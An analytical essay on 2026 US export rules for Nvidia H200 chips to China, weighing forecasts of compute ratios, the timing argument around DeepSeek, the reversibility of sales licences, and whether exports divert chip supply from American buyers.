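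After BIS published the January rule, forecasters focused on its volume cap. CNAS calculated that China could buy the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, more than twice what its own factories would make that year. IAPS used the same number in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* and expected the sales to improve China's most advanced AI considerably. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress allowed for up to a million chips, about four times its estimate of domestic output. These estimates of the cap are close, and the ratios differ mainly because the estimates of China's own production do. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a larger case, in which three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

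| Forecast | H200s sold to China | Share of that volume sold by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS and IAPS | 890,000 | At most 14% |
| Institute for Progress | Up to 1 million | At most 12% |
| Khan and colleagues | No limit; orders reached 2 million | At most 6% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 3 million | At most 4% |

Carnegie Endowment (2025) said it mattered whether America sold a few hundred thousand chips or several million. In 2026, America sold fewer than a few hundred thousand.

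The forecasts estimate what would happen if China received a given number of chips, so this does not refute them. They were less accurate about whether and when the chips would arrive. Khan and colleagues count compute in the year factories produce it, so a chip finished in December counts as much as one that has been running since January. They also wrote that China had imposed no restrictions on the H200, and expected its companies to buy in volume. IAPS thought Nvidia could easily reach the cap if BIS approved the licences. CNAS was closer, reporting in January that Chinese customs officers had orders not to admit the chip and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary.

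Even if Nvidia had delivered all 890,000 chips allowed under the cap, they would have provided little computing in 2026 on the actual timetable. With steady deliveries from August to December, the chips would have run for an average of two and a half months that year, minus installation time.

The next table shows these forecasts as changes in the total stock of compute. It starts with 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, including about 75% in the United States and 1.8 million in China. It assumes that the world and American totals grow by a factor of 2.6 in 2026 and that China adds 700,000 H100-equivalents, not counting licensed H200s. It leaves out rented compute and any chips that American buyers lose to China.

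| Licensed H200s reaching China in 2026 | US additions ÷ Chinese additions | US stock ÷ Chinese stock, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 16 |
| 122,000 | 29 | 15 |
| 890,000 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 million | 9 | 9 |

America's stock of compute was about 8 times China's at the end of 2025. On these numbers, the American lead grows during 2026 in every row, even if China gets two million H200s. CNAS likewise argued that under a fixed quota, the lead widens if American compute keeps growing about threefold a year and exports do not. Two million H200s would still nearly halve the lead America would otherwise have.

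The values in the first column are above the range that Khan and colleagues gave for unlimited sales. Most of the difference probably comes from the American total, which seems to have grown faster than they allowed for. China's stock is also uncertain. If Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips were all at the top of ChinaTalk's ranges, China would have started with about 3.0 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.8 million, and the ratios in the last column would be a fifth to a third lower.

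### DeepSeek and the argument that controls act late

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the next month. Many people took the models as proof that export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models two years after the first rule. Defenders of the controls answer that a ban doesn't stop companies from using chips they already own. They say DeepSeek trained these models largely on chips it had bought before a ban covered them, so the models' quality is weak evidence of whether the ban works.

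The general claim about timing is sound. In the worked case, a country loses only 7% of its chip-hours in the first year, and DeepSeek needed only a small fraction of a country's compute to train V3. It used 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the about 116,000 that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers bought while they could.

DeepSeek's chips came before the 2023 rule but after the 2022 one, which Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with. Timing is a poor explanation for the 2022 rule's failure, because that rule allowed a chip with the same arithmetic power as the one it was meant to keep out. Critics can fairly cite V3 as evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but not as evidence about the 2023 rule, which had been in force for only 13 months when V3 appeared.

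Another weakness of the conclusion is that no result could ever count against the controls if a good Chinese model can always be attributed to old chips. The argument needs a cutoff date, and about 2027 is reasonable. Developers have used recent generations of chips to train frontier models for about four years on average, according to Khan and colleagues, so H800s bought in 2023 should lose most of their value for that purpose by then. Strong Chinese models after that will have to come from H20s, Chinese chips, smuggled chips, rented chips or licensed H200s, and would be evidence of how well the controls cover those routes.

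By 2026 DeepSeek's founder was reportedly telling investors that computing power was China's biggest disadvantage, and buyers were paying several times the American price for banned servers. Both are what we would expect if the restrictions had a delayed but real effect. But Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on a measure of cyber skills. That is a short lag for a country with perhaps an eighth of America's compute.

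Both facts can be true because the two gaps measure different things. A developer can concentrate its chips on one good model and have few left to serve customers or try new ideas. It can also learn from published research and other companies' models. Compute controls probably do more to limit how many strong models a country can develop, and how many people can use them, than to prevent any one model. If the controls are meant to stop China from having even one capable model, V3 is a problem for them regardless of when DeepSeek bought its chips.

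### Whether permission can be taken back

Supporters of limited sales sometimes argue that allowing them is a low-risk experiment, because chips take months to reach buyers and the government has time to see the results and stop sales if it does not like them. Opponents reply that nobody can recall a chip after delivery.

The administration clearly has the power to stop sales. CNAS describes the January rule as a statement of current policy that the administration can change at any stage, and BIS ended H20 sales in April 2025 with a letter. But CNAS meant its description as a warning, because the same discretion lets officials approve more sales than the cap allows.

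The effect of stopping deliveries depends on when the government stops them. In the worked case with a 12-month delay, no units have been delivered if the government changes its mind in month 11. With a 3-month delay, a government that stops deliveries at month 12 has already let through 64 units, which give the country 42% more compute than it would otherwise have had. Those units stay in the country, but as it adds other chips, the increase they provide falls to 24% at month 24 and 12% at month 36. It falls faster in a country that adds compute quickly from other sources.

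The declining importance of older chips is the best reply to the opponents, but it applies only if the buyer can get newer ones, which a ban may prevent. The results of the computing also last. A company that trains a model on licensed H200s during those nine months keeps the model after deliveries stop.

If Washington had withdrawn permission for H200 sales at any point between December 2025 and the following spring, no licensed chips would have been left in China. By late October, up to 122,000 had been sold, equal to about 7% of the compute in China at the end of 2025. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November, total sales were still small and most were recent.

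Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion when permission to sell the H20 to China ended, and its Chinese customers had placed extra orders beforehand. Buyers who expect permission to be temporary have reason to buy as much as they can at once, which makes the permission less reversible than it appears. Sellers, however, will avoid making chips for a market that could close. CNAS argues that after one approval, chipmakers will press to sell better chips, and stopping sales will be harder than the rule's text implies.

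Renting would suit a government that wanted a reversible policy, because a provider can close a customer's account and keep the chips. Yet the US government spent most of 2026 licensing sales of chips it could not recover, then restricted rentals, which it could have ended at any time. The fee on sales and the difficulty of knowing what a remote customer is doing are among the reasons for this order, even though it made the policy harder to reverse.

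### Chips taken from other buyers

The third argument is that if factories cannot make more chips, each one that goes to China is one that an American developer does not get. The January rule reflects this reasoning. It requires the exporter to certify that filling Chinese orders will not delay US customers' orders for any of its advanced chips, taking normal lead times into account. The exporter must also certify that the exports will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

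The Institute for Progress found only weak evidence of diversion for chips already in a warehouse. It cites estimates that worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, when Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock. Few customers wanted an old model, at least at the asking price.

Yet customers were eager to rent H200s. The median on-demand price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. At $4.00, a chip rented around the clock earns $35,000 a year, more than the $27,000 that Nvidia was asking in China, though the owner also has to pay for the server, electricity and building. In November 2026 Nvidia said that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals were paying up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).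 Cloud companies still did not buy H200s, probably because data center space with power was scarce and a Blackwell earns more per megawatt. If so, the warehouse chips were of little use to American buyers. But rents have risen enough since March that this conclusion needs rechecking, and under the think tank's own strict test, a single American buyer at the Chinese price would count as diversion.

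New production is a much clearer case. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3E and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could go into 75,000 B200s. With a TPP of about 36,000 for each B200, those would have 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s:

(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) = 1.7

By this calculation, America loses more compute than China gains. The estimate is an upper bound on America's loss because it assumes that memory makers cannot produce any extra stacks and that every stack would otherwise go to an American data centre. If half the memory were additional, the ratio of America's loss to China's gain would be 0.85. Shared factory equipment affects supply more slowly. TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometre lines have 85 to 90% of their tools in common, but TSMC plans its capacity well ahead, so a short run of H200s would have little effect on the supply of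 newer chips.

Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped while it waited for a decision from Beijing and moved the capacity to its Rubin chips. Later that month, Jensen Huang said production was restarting. The pause explains why he announced the start of H200 production in both January and March, and it shows that Nvidia could move capacity between the two products. The 250,000 H200s would have displaced up to 187,500 B200s, or about 430,000 H100-equivalents, which is under 2% of the compute the United States probably added in 2026. Filling all of China's orders would have taken 1.3 million new H200s, including those 250,000, and displaced up to 9% of that compute.

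Exporters can therefore certify old stock easily, but certifying new production is nearly impossible. CNAS doubted that any exporter could credibly do so while TSMC and the memory makers were sold out. The phrase about normal lead times could help exporters, since a customer who already expects to wait a year may not count as delayed. The rule also protects only buyers who will use the chips in the United States, so a European or Japanese company that loses its place in line to a Chinese one has no protection.

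Nvidia's Colette Kress said the remote-access rule would not affect the company's total revenue because of the backlog of demand for chips such as Vera Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. That would be 8 to 12% of a year's total revenue at the rate Nvidia forecast for the quarter to January.

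Both could be right if Jefferies was counting only the sales that the rule prevents. When a product is short, what a company sells depends on how much it can make:

sales = the smaller of supply and demand

Losing some customers does not reduce Nvidia's sales as long as the remaining ones want more than it can supply. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Kress said on the call that demand was far above supply. The day after the rule came out, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* noted that Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the quarter beat the analysts' average of $125.25 billion. Kress had a strong incentive to reassure investors that week, but other sources document the shortage well.

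The claim depends on two further conditions. Other customers must want the same products, which is likely for the Blackwell and Rubin chips that go to data centres in South-East Asia but less likely for H200s already in stock. The shortage must also last, and Nvidia expects it to continue until at least January 2028. If demand weakens before then, the loss of Chinese customers will start to cost Nvidia money.

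If Kress is right, her statement supports the argument Nvidia had to certify against when it applied for H200 licences. Nvidia can sell a chip refused to a Malaysian data centre to another buyer at no cost to itself only because that buyer was already waiting, and would have kept waiting if the original sale had gone ahead. This applies to new, current-generation chips but not to the old H200s. The next buyer may be in the Gulf or Europe, or may be an American company with no powered building to put the chip in.
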